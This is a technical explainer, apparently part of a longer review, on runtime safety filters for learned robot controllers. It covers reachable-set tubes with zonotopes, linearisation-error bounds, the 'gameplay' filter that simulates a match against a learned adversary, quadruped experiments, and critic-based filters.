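5. **Test the tube.** At every step, the tube must stay clear of the failure set, with the car's body added to each possible position. The corrected controls, ū_τ plus anything in K_τ R_τ, must also stay within the actuator limits.

If both tests succeed, the filter applies the task action and stores the plan. If either fails, it discards the task action and takes the next step of the last plan that passed:

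u = ū_τ + K_τ (x − x̄_τ).

The filter formula in the *ISAACS* preprint contains only the second term. It also needs the reference control ū_τ, because the tube and the actuator test both assume it. Without ū_τ, a cart that followed its reference perfectly would have no deviation to correct and so would not brake.

In a certified plan, the neural network only generates the reference, which is a fixed list of numbers by the time of the check. If the filter has to intervene, the linear tracker steers the robot. This makes the calculation much easier because it doesn't have to bound the network's output across a whole set of states. But it also means that the network's training against an adversary helps only indirectly, because the network learned to react to pushes and can't do so while the robot follows a stored plan.

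### Minkowski sums and zonotopes

The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from the first set and one from the second. For example, [−0.08, 0.08] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.18, 0.18]. In the plane, the sum of a square and a diagonal line segment is a hexagon. The recursion uses this operation because any deviation in R_τ may coincide with any disturbance in D, so it must cover every combination.

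Hsu and colleagues store the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators, and contains all points

c + a₁g₁ + … + a_m g_m, with every coefficient aᵢ between −1 and 1.

Both operations in the recursion are then exact and take little computation. A zonotope is multiplied by a matrix by multiplying its centre and each generator. Two zonotopes are added by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. The actuator test requires only the farthest extent of a zonotope in a direction v, which is v·c + |v·g₁| + … + |v·g_m|.

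For the race car, every step adds five generators, one for each component of the disturbance, and a box for the linearisation error would add more. After 51 steps there are at least 255. A five-dimensional zonotope with 255 generators can have over 340 million corners, so a program that stored the corners would be useless inside a control loop.

Star sets are more flexible than zonotopes because they also allow linear constraints on the coefficients. This makes them tighter, but they take many more numbers to describe. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) reports that describing a vehicle's reachable set as a star set takes around 100,000 numbers. It converts the star sets to zonotopes described by the range of each variable, which takes around ten numbers.

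### Why the tube needs feedback

The simplest possible tube has one state variable. Let the deviation follow δ' = δ + δu + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, and let the tracker apply δu = −0.2δ, so that

δ' = 0.8δ + d.

The deviation after one step is at most 0.1. After two it is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18, and after three at most 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.244. The half-width r of the tube keeps growing, but never exceeds the value at which r = 0.8r + 0.1, which is 0.5. Without feedback it would grow by 0.1 at every step. On a machine that is unstable by itself, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, the deviation grows even when the disturbance stops. If it grows by a fifth per step, the half-widths are these:

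| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback, δ' = 0.8δ + d | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.500 |
| No feedback, δ' = δ + d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Unstable, no feedback, δ' = 1.2δ + d | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.364 | 2.6 | 4,550 |

All three rows have the same disturbance bound. The tube in the last row is useless at step 50 because it would overlap an obstacle almost anywhere. *Layered Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Robust Stabilization of Hybrid Systems* (2025) states more generally that with a precomputed control sequence and no feedback, the bound on the deviation grows exponentially with time. These tubes come from robust model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the usual setup for mobile robots. The planner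 shrinks every constraint by the size of the tube, and a feedback law that runs faster than the planner keeps the robot inside the tube.

Feedback uses up actuator capacity. In the scalar example, the correction can reach 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly enough to cancel the disturbance, so the reference control must stay at least 0.1 away from the actuator's limits. A fallback trained only to avoid failure tends to push the actuator to its limits. The cart's best fallback brakes as hard as it can, so a tracker cannot brake harder. Hsu and colleagues note that K can be scaled down until the actuator test is met. For a cart under full braking, K must be scaled to zero, and the tube then widens as it would without feedback. A gentler fallback could have a narrower tube, but would take longer to stop the cart.

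*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) shows how small the margin can be. Its filter, designed for a two-wheeled balancing robot, explicitly reserves actuator capacity. On the linear model, the filter kept the robot safe in all 16 extreme combinations of the uncertain parameters. In the hardest test, with motor torque limited to 1.18 N·m, the smallest reserve was 0.007 N·m. In a similar stress test on a nonlinear model of the robot, the filter was left with no admissible action.

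### The finite-horizon theorem

Hsu and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds in the starting state with the fallback's action replacing the task action, the filter keeps the system out of the failure set for at least H + 1 steps, whatever disturbances within D occur.

If a plan has passed the check, the deviation after the first step is in R₁, since R₁ contains the effect of every disturbance on that step. If the deviation δ at step τ is in R_τ, the next deviation is A_τ δ + B_τ d + e, because the actuator test ensures that the motors can deliver the correction K_τ δ. The first term is in A_τ R_τ, the second in B_τ D and the third in E_τ, so their sum is in R_{τ+1}. By induction, the state stays in the tube up to step H + 1, and the check has established that the tube doesn't touch the failure set.

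The filter can keep testing new task actions without losing this protection. If a new action passes, it comes with a new plan that is safe for another H + 1 steps. If it fails, the filter continues with the old plan. The state is still in the old tube because the filter has followed that plan since the last action that passed, so the next step is safe unless the old plan has run out.

By the same argument, a slow computation is not dangerous. If a check does not finish in time, the filter can treat the action as rejected and take the next step of the stored plan.

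### What happens when the plan runs out

If no task action has passed the check by the end of the stored plan, the filter hands control to the learned fallback without a certificate. The theorem doesn't rule out that the robot is by then in a state where no control can guarantee safety. For example, the cart 2.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s cannot stop in time in the worst case. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after about 1.18 seconds. A check with a one-second horizon would miss this collision because the cart is still 0.25 m from the wall after one second.

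A longer horizon helps in this case, but a machine may still be heading for a failure just beyond it, however long it is. Derajić observes that lengthening the horizon postpones the problem and requires more and more computation. A terminal set T, the counterpart of the target set in reach–avoid training, avoids this. A known controller must be able to keep the system in T, clear of failure, against every disturbance in D. Hsu and colleagues also require the whole cross-section of the tube to lie inside T at some step within the horizon. If no later action passes the check, the filter follows the last passing plan into T and then switches to the controller for T, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

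For the cart, T can be the set of states where it is stopped short of the wall, provided the brakes can hold it there against the disturbance. From 3.5 m at 3 m/s, the slowest stop takes two seconds, so with time steps of 0.1 s the horizon needs at least 20 steps. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also uses stopped states, which are known to be safe for its simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. This makes a filter provably valid if it simulates the fallback far enough ahead, even though the fallback itself has no guarantee.

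Requiring a standstill rules out many safe plans. A car on a motorway may be safer moving than stopped, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Derajić describes a less restrictive kind of terminal set, which admits every state from which a safe continuation exists, moving or not. In the limit, this is the maximal safe set, which required too much computation. In practice the designer needs a terminal set T that is small enough to verify and large enough to reach within the horizon. The race car experiments used a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds. Hsu and colleagues describe no terminal set for them, so the finite-horizon theorem is the one that applies to those tests.

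### The missing bound on linearisation error

The proof requires E_τ to contain the linearisation error at every step. Hsu and colleagues did not compute such a box in the experiment. They enlarged the disturbance bound by 5 per cent in each dimension to account for the error, then propagated the larger set.

This works if the linearisation error is always small compared with the disturbance. But the error grows with the square of the deviation, while the 5 per cent allowance stays the same size. The scalar example shows what can go wrong. Add a curvature term to the true dynamics:

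δ' = 0.8δ + 0.1δ² + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1.

A check that ignores the curvature and raises the bound on d to 0.105 produces a tube whose half-width never exceeds 0.525. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, the deviation is inside the tube after four steps, but by the sixth step it is 0.395 and the tube's half-width is 0.387. After 50 steps the deviation is about 0.84 and still rising towards 1. If an obstacle were 0.6 from the reference, the check would pass but the robot would hit the obstacle.

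For the race car, a rough estimate suggests that the allowance is small. The tests used a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s on the car's position, which is 1 cm per time step, so the 5 per cent allowance is half a millimetre. At 1 m/s, a heading deviation of 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees) produces a linearisation error of about half a millimetre per step in the forward direction. The permitted heading disturbance would cause such a deviation within a second if the tracker did nothing. The allowance may well have been enough, since the tracker does act and earlier steps leave some slack in the tube, but *ISAACS* contains no argument that it was.

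The recursion has a smaller gap at its first step, where R₁ = B₀ D includes no box for linearisation error. That formula is exact only if the next state depends linearly on the disturbance. For the car, the dependence is not quite linear, because a disturbance to the heading bends the path within the step.

The theorem still holds for filters that use a true E_τ. The filter in the experiment had a perfect safety record, but that is an empirical result. It would follow from the theorem only if someone showed that the extra 5 per cent covers the linearisation error over the whole range of states in the test. The car's disturbance acts on all five state variables, so enlarging D widens the tube in every direction. On a machine whose disturbance acts on only some of the state variables, the linearisation error could push the state in a direction where enlarging D does not widen the tube.

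A true bound is possible when the model has known second derivatives. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, use an allowance of the form

μ r² + w,

where r is the largest deviation in the tube at that step, μ is half the strongest curvature of the dynamics anywhere in the permitted region, and w is the effect of the disturbance. Applied to the scalar example, with μ = 0.1, this gives half-widths of 0.1, 0.181 and 0.248, and a limit of 1, which is exactly what the worst disturbance achieves. It also shows how sensitive a true bound is. If μ were even slightly above 0.1, the half-width would have no limit, and a check with a long enough horizon would reject everything. Leeman and colleagues mention that engineers can instead tune the allowance on sampled data. That brings back the difficulty with the 5 per cent, since a sample can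 miss the largest error.

### Other premises of the proof

The recursion starts from a single known state. *ISAACS* and the controller of Leeman and colleagues both assume the robot can measure its state exactly. If a robot could only estimate its position to within 10 cm, the recursion would have to start from a set of that size, and the tube would be wider from the first step.

The theorem also applies only at the time steps. A car at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between two steps that are 0.1 s apart, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle between steps even if the tube's cross-sections at both steps are clear. Shorter steps or sets that cover whole time intervals address this but require more computation.

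*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody had formally verified any zonotope reachability tool, so a programming error could also undermine a guarantee that is sound on paper. A theorem prover could in principle check the results, but the method that the prover KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic can't handle sets with many dimensions. In the paper's pipeline, a fast, unverified tool computes the set, and the pipeline then produces a certificate that the prover can check. As in *ISAACS*, a trusted component checks the output of an untrusted one, which here is the reachability tool.

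### Set-based checks without a learned fallback

The plans to be checked can also come from random sampling instead of a learned fallback. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw many random control sequences, compute a reachable tube for each, discard those whose tubes touch an obstacle, and choose the best of the rest. Their sets are boxes, with a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. The state can leave a box only by crossing a face, so the program only has to find the greatest speed at which any disturbance could push a state on each face outwards, and move the face at that speed. Bounding every possible trajectory this way takes about twice as much computation as simulating one.

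The software derives the outward speeds from the model's equations by interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. It doesn't linearise the equations, so there is no linearisation error to bound. Gould and colleagues applied it to a vehicle model with six state variables, including the engine and tyre slip. In simulated races, adding reachable sets to their planner cut safety violations by over 99 per cent, and the resulting planner drove a model racing car without a crash. The planner they compare it with most closely needs a precomputed table of safety values.

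Violations did not fall to zero, even though a plan that passes the check is safe under every permitted disturbance. One reason could be that the theorem applies to a single plan over a finite horizon and doesn't show that another safe plan will exist at the next cycle. The sampled plans also contain no feedback, so their tubes widen like those in the lower rows of the table.

Boxes can overestimate the reachable set when the dynamics rotate it. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.41 times as wide. Ten such rotations, with a new box after each, make it 32 times as wide, although the true set has not grown. A zonotope stays exact because its generators rotate with the set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports extreme growth on a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four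 propellers, where the software that Gould and colleagues use returned tubes of infinite volume in up to 95 per cent of cases. The paper's method took about as long and gave much tighter sets. It also handles neural networks inside the loop, and it ran on a combined model of six quadrotors with 72 state variables.

The same paper tightens the sets further by splitting the inputs into smaller pieces, computing a tube for each piece in parallel and taking the union. Smaller pieces mean smaller deviations, and linearisation errors shrink with the square of the deviation. SafeRoboticsLab's *TreeReach*, a code repository from the Princeton laboratory that developed ISAACS, replaces the single tube with a tree of forward-reachable sets. The benefit presumably comes partly from the same effect and partly from letting the fallback choose a new reference on each branch, whereas with a single tube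 it has to track one reference whatever the disturbance does. In the repository's race-car examples, the intervention rate is 18 per cent with the tree and 48 per cent with the original check. The readme contains no proof that the tree keeps the guarantee, and two examples are too few to establish the size of the gain.

Leeman and colleagues go furthest towards a guarantee for all time. At each cycle, their controller optimises the reference, the feedback and the size of the tube together, and the plan must end in a terminal set that they have verified with the same error bound. They prove that if the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has one at every later time, and that the system never violates its constraints. In simulation, their controller landed a rocket with steerable thrust and took 19.7 milliseconds per cycle on average. Because it is a complete controller with its own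 objective rather than a separate filter, an engineer would have to redesign it to put it behind an arbitrary task policy.

For small models, the solver by Weekly and Bayen can recompute the exact backward tube instead. In one of their simulations, six quadcopters respond to a wildfire in wind that varies over space and time, and one computation covers the whole fleet in 4 milliseconds per cycle.

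### Why legged robots are harder

Forward sets are hard to compute for legged robots mainly because the robots' feet hit the ground, not because there are many state variables. The 72-variable example shows that a large number of variables is manageable, and multiplying a few hundred generators by a 36 × 36 matrix is quick.

If a foot is coming down at 2 m/s and the tube leaves its height uncertain by 1 cm, the moment of touchdown is uncertain by 5 milliseconds. During that time the foot may still be moving at 2 m/s or may have stopped, so the set becomes 2 m/s wide in velocity almost at once. A linear model around the reference doesn't predict this spread, because the reference foot lands at one definite moment. Leeman and colleagues require dynamics that are twice continuously differentiable, which rules out impacts. Many simulators replace an impact with a very stiff spring, which makes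 the derivatives exist but the curvature very large. In the scalar example, a curvature coefficient just above 0.1 was enough to leave the tube's width without a limit.

The alternative is to follow each contact mode separately. A four-legged robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground. Each uncertain touchdown splits the tube in two, so ten in a row could produce 1,024 branches. The tracking controller also differs between modes, and a robot that misidentifies its mode may push down with a foot that isn't touching the ground.

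In *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026) compute a reachable set for the swing of one step of a simplified two-legged walker with a regular gait. They find where this set meets the surface on which the foot touches down, and map those states through the impact. If the result fits strictly inside the set they started from, the walker can repeat the step forever without leaving that set. Such a set could serve as a terminal set for a robot that is safer walking than standing still. They stress that these calculations can require a lot of computation for machines with many contacts, and theirs covers only one gait of one reduced model.

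*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses backward reachability and includes hardware tests on quadrupeds. Its filter needs an explicit description of every contact mode and of the surfaces where one mode changes into another. The paper leaves high-dimensional models to future work, along with black-box systems, whose modes have to be learned from data.

The simulators used for training are usually black boxes too, but the reachable-set check needs derivatives at every step and a proven limit on how fast they change. It also needs a terminal set, and for a quadruped even a crouch qualifies only if someone can show that the feet won't slip under the worst permitted push. When Hsu and colleagues took ISAACS from the race car to a quadruped, they left out the reachable sets and used the learned safety value to decide when to intervene.

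## The case for simulating one match against a learned adversary

Nguyen and colleagues designed the gameplay filter for walking robots, whose foot contacts make reachable sets hard to compute. The filter reuses the simulator, fallback policy and learned adversary from training while the robot is operating. Before each decision, it simulates one match in which the robot takes the task policy's proposed action and then follows the fallback policy, while the adversary attacks throughout. If the robot loses, the filter blocks the action.

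One match can replace a whole set of futures if the opponent is the right one. Once the plan is fixed (the task action, then the fallback), each sequence of disturbances d leads to one outcome J(d), which is negative if the robot fails. Let d* be the permitted sequence with the lowest outcome. Then

J(d) ≥ J(d*) for every permitted d,

so a plan that survives d* survives everything else within the bound. When the cart brakes from 3 m/s, its worst-case stop takes two seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 s. If the disturbance is at one of its two extremes at each step, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Simulating the one that pushes towards the wall at every step is enough, because a cart that stops in time against that sequence stops in time against all the others.

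The worst sequence for the cart is obvious. For the quadruped, each disturbance consists of six numbers (three for the force and three for the point where it acts), so a 300-step future contains 1,800 numbers. No computer can search that space between two steps of a walking robot. The filter therefore relies on the search done during training and uses the learned adversary's attack as d*.

### The monitor

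Let x be the current state, H the number of simulated steps, and π_task, π_fallback and π_adv the three policies. The match runs as follows:

x̂₀ = x

x̂₁ = f(x̂₀, π_task(x̂₀), π_adv(x̂₀))

x̂_{τ+1} = f(x̂_τ, π_fallback(x̂_τ), π_adv(x̂_τ)) for τ = 1, …, H − 1.

The filter passes the task action if and only if

there is a step τ from 1 to H with x̂_τ in the target set T, and none of x̂₁, …, x̂_τ is in the failure set F.

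Otherwise it applies the fallback, which is the learned reach–avoid controller outside T and the simple stance controller inside it.

A match ends when the simulated robot fails, reaches T, or completes H steps without doing either. Only reaching T counts as a win. The simulation usually doesn't need all H steps because it stops as soon as the robot reaches T. In the first preprint of the paper, the response time hardly changed when the horizon grew from 10 to 300 steps.

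The cart from the earlier example starts 6 m from the wall at 3 m/s and twice proposes to coast for half a second. Here T is the set of states in which the cart stands still short of the wall. In the first match, the cart stops 0.92 m from the wall against a full-strength push, so the filter allows the action. In the second, it hits the wall at 2 m/s after one second of braking, so the filter brakes instead. Both decisions agree with the exact filter's because the fallback and the adversary are perfect in this example.

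The gameplay filter can treat the simulator as a black box, so it needs no derivatives, error boxes or list of contact modes. When it intervenes, the learned fallback network, rather than a linear tracker, controls the robot and can react to a push as it did in training.

### Deciding every L steps

The monitor above assumes that a match takes no time. In practice the robot keeps moving while the computer simulates, so the filter decides for L steps at a time and each match has three phases:

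1. For the first L steps, the simulated robot follows whichever policy the filter chose last time. That policy already controls the real robot while the computation runs.
2. For the next L steps it follows the task policy, which is the candidate under test.
3. From step 2L to step H it follows the fallback.

The adversary attacks in all three phases. The task policy gets control for the second block of L steps only if the simulated robot reaches T at step 2L or later without failing first. Reaching T earlier doesn't count, because the task policy would still be in control and might move the robot out of T again.

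Suppose a match at step 0 approves the task policy for steps L to 2L. The next match starts at step L and tests whether the task policy may continue until step 3L. If the robot loses that match, the fallback takes over at step 2L, from where it won in the first match. By then, the real robot will have met different disturbances and will be in a different state from the simulated one. The first match's result applies to that state only if its adversary was the worst possible.

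With a perfect adversary, the first phase could never end in a fall, because an earlier match would have shown it to be safe. Nguyen and colleagues' adversary is a neural network and may be imperfect, so they check the first phase for a fall anyway and switch to the fallback if they find one. Longer blocks also reduce rapid switching between policies near the edge of the safe set, but they make the filter intervene earlier, because the task policy must stay harmless over a longer period for the filter to let it continue.

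The tests on real robots used L = 10 and H = 300, or three seconds of simulated time. About 3.5 times per second, the robot sent its estimated state over a wireless link to a separate computer and received a yes or no. The match ran on one core of a laptop processor, and the wireless trip accounted for about 70 per cent of the delay. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the Unitree Go2's second onboard computer could do the job about as fast.

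The figures for L and the call rate are hard to reconcile. Ten simulated steps last 0.1 seconds, while 3.5 calls per second leave about 0.29 seconds between calls. If the calls came that slowly, the task policy kept control for nearly three times as long as the simulated match lasted.

### What a predicted loss proves

If the simulator is right, a simulated fall means that some permitted sequence of disturbances makes this plan fail, because the adversary's disturbances all lie within the bound and the simulated fallback is the same network that would drive the real robot. This is true even if the adversary is mediocre, since one such sequence is enough. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter "isn't falsely crying wolf", and add that they can prove nothing comparable about a neural critic's predictions. The filter can also log the simulated fall, so that an engineer can later look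 up which accident an intervention was meant to prevent.

The claim is correct for the plan that the filter tested, but the robot may have a safer one. Suppose the cart with the weak fallback, which brakes at only 1.5 m/s², is 4 m from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s. In the match, it hits the wall at 1 m/s. A better fallback would have stopped within 3 m, so the state belongs to the maximal safe set and the exact filter would have allowed more. A predicted loss therefore rules out a false alarm about the installed fallback, but the filter can still be far too conservative given what the machine could do.

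A predicted loss also doesn't show that intervening will help. Suppose the task policy in the same state commands full braking at 2 m/s². The filter simulates one step of full braking followed by the weak fallback, predicts a crash, and replaces the full braking with weaker braking. Under the worst disturbance, the cart then crashes because the filter intervened. With a perfect adversary, a filter that starts from a safe distance never reaches this state, since it would have switched to the fallback while 4.5 m remained. It can reach this state if it is switched on too late or if a gust exceeds the bound. Nguyen and colleagues advise designers to make T large enough to contain every expected starting state, which addresses the first case.

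The claim also applies only to matches that end in a fall. The filter also intervenes when the H steps run out before the robot reaches T, even though the robot did not fall in the simulation and may have been safe but slow to settle.

### What a predicted win proves

A predicted win shows that the fallback survives one attack. It shows that the fallback survives every attack only if the simulated one was the worst, which the match cannot establish. When the match against the half-strength adversary clears the cart to continue at 3 m/s, 2.8 m from the wall, running another match at the next cycle is too late. A full-strength disturbance drives the cart into the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s even if it brakes at once.

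The adversary may also be too weak in the first part of each match, when the task policy is in control. After joint training, Nguyen and colleagues freeze the fallback and train the adversary further to harm that one controller as much as possible. But Oh and colleagues point out that a disturbance policy that is worst for the controller it trained against need not be worst for other actions. If the fallback would lean left in some state, the adversary may have learned to push left. If the task policy leans right in that state, the same push would steady the robot, and the match would not test a push to the right. The effect is probably small over a single 10-millisecond step, but with L = 10 the task policy may be in control for the first 20 steps.

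The reachable-set check has the opposite strengths. The table assumes that the model is correct and that the reachable sets include a valid bound on the linearisation error.

| Check | If the filter accepts the action | If the filter rejects the action |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-reachable sets | The plan is safe against every permitted disturbance, up to the horizon | Possibly a false alarm, because the sets may be too large |
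| One simulated match | The plan survives one attack | If the simulated robot fell, a permitted disturbance defeats the plan |
| Learned safety value alone | No proof | No proof |

The column for accepted actions is the one that matters for safety, and there the match offers much less than the sets do. Oh and colleagues list simulated matches among the methods that can supply "explicit certificates" for a learned controller. That term fits a predicted fall, but it fits a predicted win only if someone has shown separately that the adversary is the worst one. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't show this, since it only guarantees an adversary that no small change would improve.

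Simulating a match is still likely to be more reliable than using the critic's estimate. The critic has to predict the fallback's behavior, the physics and the adversary's attack all at once. In a match, the fallback is known exactly and the simulator computes the physics, so the remaining uncertainty is about the adversary and the simulator's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report that their critic was often unreliable or too conservative in practice. A filter based on the critic also needs a safety-value threshold that engineers have to tune before deployment, whereas a match gives a win or a loss.

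### Why a short horizon is safe with a target set

An avoid-only check passes an action if the simulated robot doesn't fail within H steps. The gameplay filter also requires the robot to reach T within those steps. If H is too short, the avoid-only check can pass unsafe actions, while the gameplay filter can reject safe ones.

With a one-second horizon, an avoid-only check passes the doomed cart at 2.5 m and 3 m/s, because the crash comes just after the horizon ends. The reach–avoid check rejects it, because the cart hasn't stopped by then. It also rejects the harmless proposal to coast from 6 m, since that cart needs about 2.7 seconds to stop. If the robot wins a reach–avoid match within a short horizon, it also wins within a longer one, so extending the horizon can only remove interventions from that check, whereas it can only add them to an avoid-only check.

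Designers seldom know in advance how long a horizon a machine needs. If they guess too low, the reach–avoid rule reduces performance, while the avoid-only rule reduces safety. Nguyen and colleagues defend choosing the reach–avoid rule because, when in doubt, it is better to approach the safety boundary from the safe side. They also argue that the extra caution disappears with a long enough horizon. A robot that can stay safe at all can usually reach a stable stance eventually, so the two requirements are nearly equivalent. The filter accepts an arrival at any step up to H, which is less restrictive than the common requirement in predictive control that the plan be in the terminal set at its last step.

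They tested this in simulation by varying H on the quadruped. With the reach–avoid rule, the robot stayed safe in every run at every horizon, down to H = 10 (a tenth of a second). Shorter horizons only made the filter intervene more often. With the avoid-only rule and H = 10, the robot violated safety more often than with no filter at all, probably because such a filter switches to the fallback when the robot is already falling, and the sudden change of controller makes things worse.

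The filter achieved its perfect record at H = 10 while allowing very little walking, because the robot can reach a crouch within a tenth of a second only if it is almost in one already. The result also depends on T being as safe as the filter assumes. For the quadruped, T requires all four feet within 5 cm of the ground, every corner of the torso below 40 cm, speeds below 0.2 m/s in each direction and rotation below 10 degrees per second about each axis. Nguyen and colleagues chose this set empirically, as the neighbourhood of a stance that a simple leg controller holds well, but they did not prove that the controller keeps the robot there under every push of 50 N. The record also covers only the disturbances in that test, and the filter did far worse against adversaries that they trained specially to defeat it.

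### The robots and the tests

Nguyen and colleagues ran the filter on two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. Each has 36 state variables: six for the torso's position and orientation, twelve for the joint angles, and the rate of change of each. The controller sends a command to each of the twelve joint motors. The filter's networks receive no camera images. On the S40 they also receive no foot-sensor data, so the robot has to infer from its own motion whether a foot is on the ground.

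The operational design domain was flat ground and a force of up to 50 N in any direction, applied within a box on the torso 20 cm long, 20 cm wide and 5 cm high. To move from the S40 to the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the robot model in the simulator and added four inputs for the Go2's foot sensors. They kept every training setting and did not tune the filter on the physical robots. This supports the claim that the method is general, at least across quadrupeds of similar size.

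On the S40, they compared the gameplay filter with a critic filter and with the unfiltered task policy, a hand-designed walking gait. The critic filter intervenes when the learned safety value drops below a threshold, which they had tuned in simulation. In the first test, the robot had to cross flat ground while a person pulled on it with a rope. In the second, it had to cross a 2 by 4 m area with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high. Each controller had ten runs in each test.

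| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Task policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tugging: safe runs** | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Intervention rate | 17% | 10% | – |
| Average peak force, safe runs | 67.5 N | 73.7 N | – |
| Average peak force, failed runs | 59.8 N | 53.6 N | 56.5 N |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| **Uneven ground: safe runs** | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
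| Intervention rate | 19% | 22% | – |
| Average time to the goal | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

The intervention rates and times are averages over successful runs only. In one of the critic filter's runs on uneven ground, the robot stayed upright but never reached the goal.

### How strong the tugging results are

A run contained several pulls, so Nguyen and colleagues also counted them separately. They treated any force of at least 10 N as part of an attack and counted a new attack after a pause of at least one second. They attributed each fall to the attack just before it. By that count, the gameplay filter withstood 53 of 56 attacks in its ten runs, the critic filter 22 of 28 and the task policy 6 of 16. The number of attacks differs mainly because a fall ends a run.

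Of the 56 attacks on the gameplay filter, 35 were within the 50 N bound or at most 10 per cent above it. The filter fell three times, so it withstood at least 32 of those 35 and at least 18 of the 21 stronger ones. The critic filter fell in a run where the force never exceeded 40 N, and the task policy fell in one where it never exceeded 41.4 N, so both clearly failed within the bound. The gameplay filter had no such recorded failure, since all three of its failed runs included a force above 50 N. But nearly all of its runs exceeded 50 N at some point, so there was hardly any chance to observe one.

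Nguyen and colleagues warn that the runs are not strictly comparable. The person holding the rope heard and saw alerts when the force reached 80 and 100 per cent of the bound, but could not repeat the same pulls for each controller. For example, the critic filter's safe runs had higher peak forces than the gameplay filter's, which does not show that the critic filter is stronger. Little can be concluded from the gap of about 6 N between their failed runs either.

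Ten runs is also a very small sample. If the two filters were equally good, the gameplay filter would still lead by 7 to 4 or more about one time in five. Its advantage over the unfiltered task policy is much clearer, since a 7 to 0 result would occur by chance less than once in 600. The tugging test shows that the filter keeps the robot on its feet where the task policy alone does not, but it does not show how much of this is due to simulating matches instead of using the critic.

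### Uneven ground, and what the filter cost

The comparison between the two filters is clearer on uneven ground, where a result of 10 to 5 would occur about one time in 60 if they were equally good. But no version of the worst-case argument applies there, because the operational design domain and every simulated match included only flat ground. The filter's predictions were wrong, yet it still kept the robot upright. This may be because a fallback trained to resist pushes from every side also copes with a foot that lands too high or too low.

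The gameplay filter slowed the robot considerably. On uneven ground it took two and a half times as long to reach the goal as the task policy did in its five successful runs. The critic filter took about twice as long as the task policy and kept the robot safe no more often. Under tugging, both filtered robots needed about 26 seconds, although the gameplay filter's intervention rate was 17 per cent and the critic filter's was 10 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two filters' intervention rates as similar, which is true on uneven ground but not under tugging.

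Neither the argument nor these tests justify relying on the filter where a fall could injure someone. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed it, state that the method should not be relied on alone in a truly safety-critical system.

Later work by some of the same researchers, including Nguyen, kept the adversarial training but dropped the simulated matches at runtime. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to play a touchdown game in which it tries to get past a human opponent, or to stop one, without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Its safety filter uses the learned value to choose an acceptable action close to the one the task policy proposed. A gameplay filter can only switch between the task policy and the fallback, which is a drawback in a game where the robot has to stay near its opponent and keep playing. Wu and colleagues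 chose the value-based filter because its overrides interfere less with the task, but they gave up the proof a simulated match can provide that a particular intervention answered a real threat.

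## The case for relying on the learned safety value at runtime

Training already produces a critic that estimates the safety value of any action in any state, and some researchers build the runtime filter on that estimate alone. Evaluating the critic takes one pass through a small neural network, so the robot needs no onboard simulator and engineers need no equations of motion. Wu and colleagues ran their filter and task policy 50 times a second on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer, whereas the gameplay filter's matches ran about 3.5 times a second on a laptop. A critic also gives each action a number rather than a yes or no, so a filter can adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it. If the critic's estimate is enough, researchers should focus on improving the value function rather than on runtime checks.

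### Why a simple threshold acts too late

The simplest critic filter passes the task action while the safety value V(x) of the current state is positive, and switches to the fallback policy when V(x) reaches zero. The filter acts only once per control cycle, so the state may leave the safe set between cycles, which a filter that reacted instantly would prevent.

Suppose the cart is 3.2 m from the wall, moving towards it at 3 m/s. It needs 3 m to stop in the worst case, so its safety value is 0.2 m and the filter lets it coast for another 0.1 s. By then it may be 2.9 m from the wall, moving at 3.05 m/s and needing 3.1 m to stop. The value has gone from 0.2 m to −0.2 m within one cycle, so the filter switches too late.

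Engineers usually set the filter to switch to the safety controller at a safety value somewhat above zero, which they tune by hand. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes the extra margin instead. It starts with the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no controller can guarantee avoiding failure, and adds every state from which the system could enter the tube within one control cycle. For that cycle, it assumes the worst case for both the disturbance and the control, because the task policy may propose any action. If the cart can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the filter then has to switch 3.83 m from the wall.

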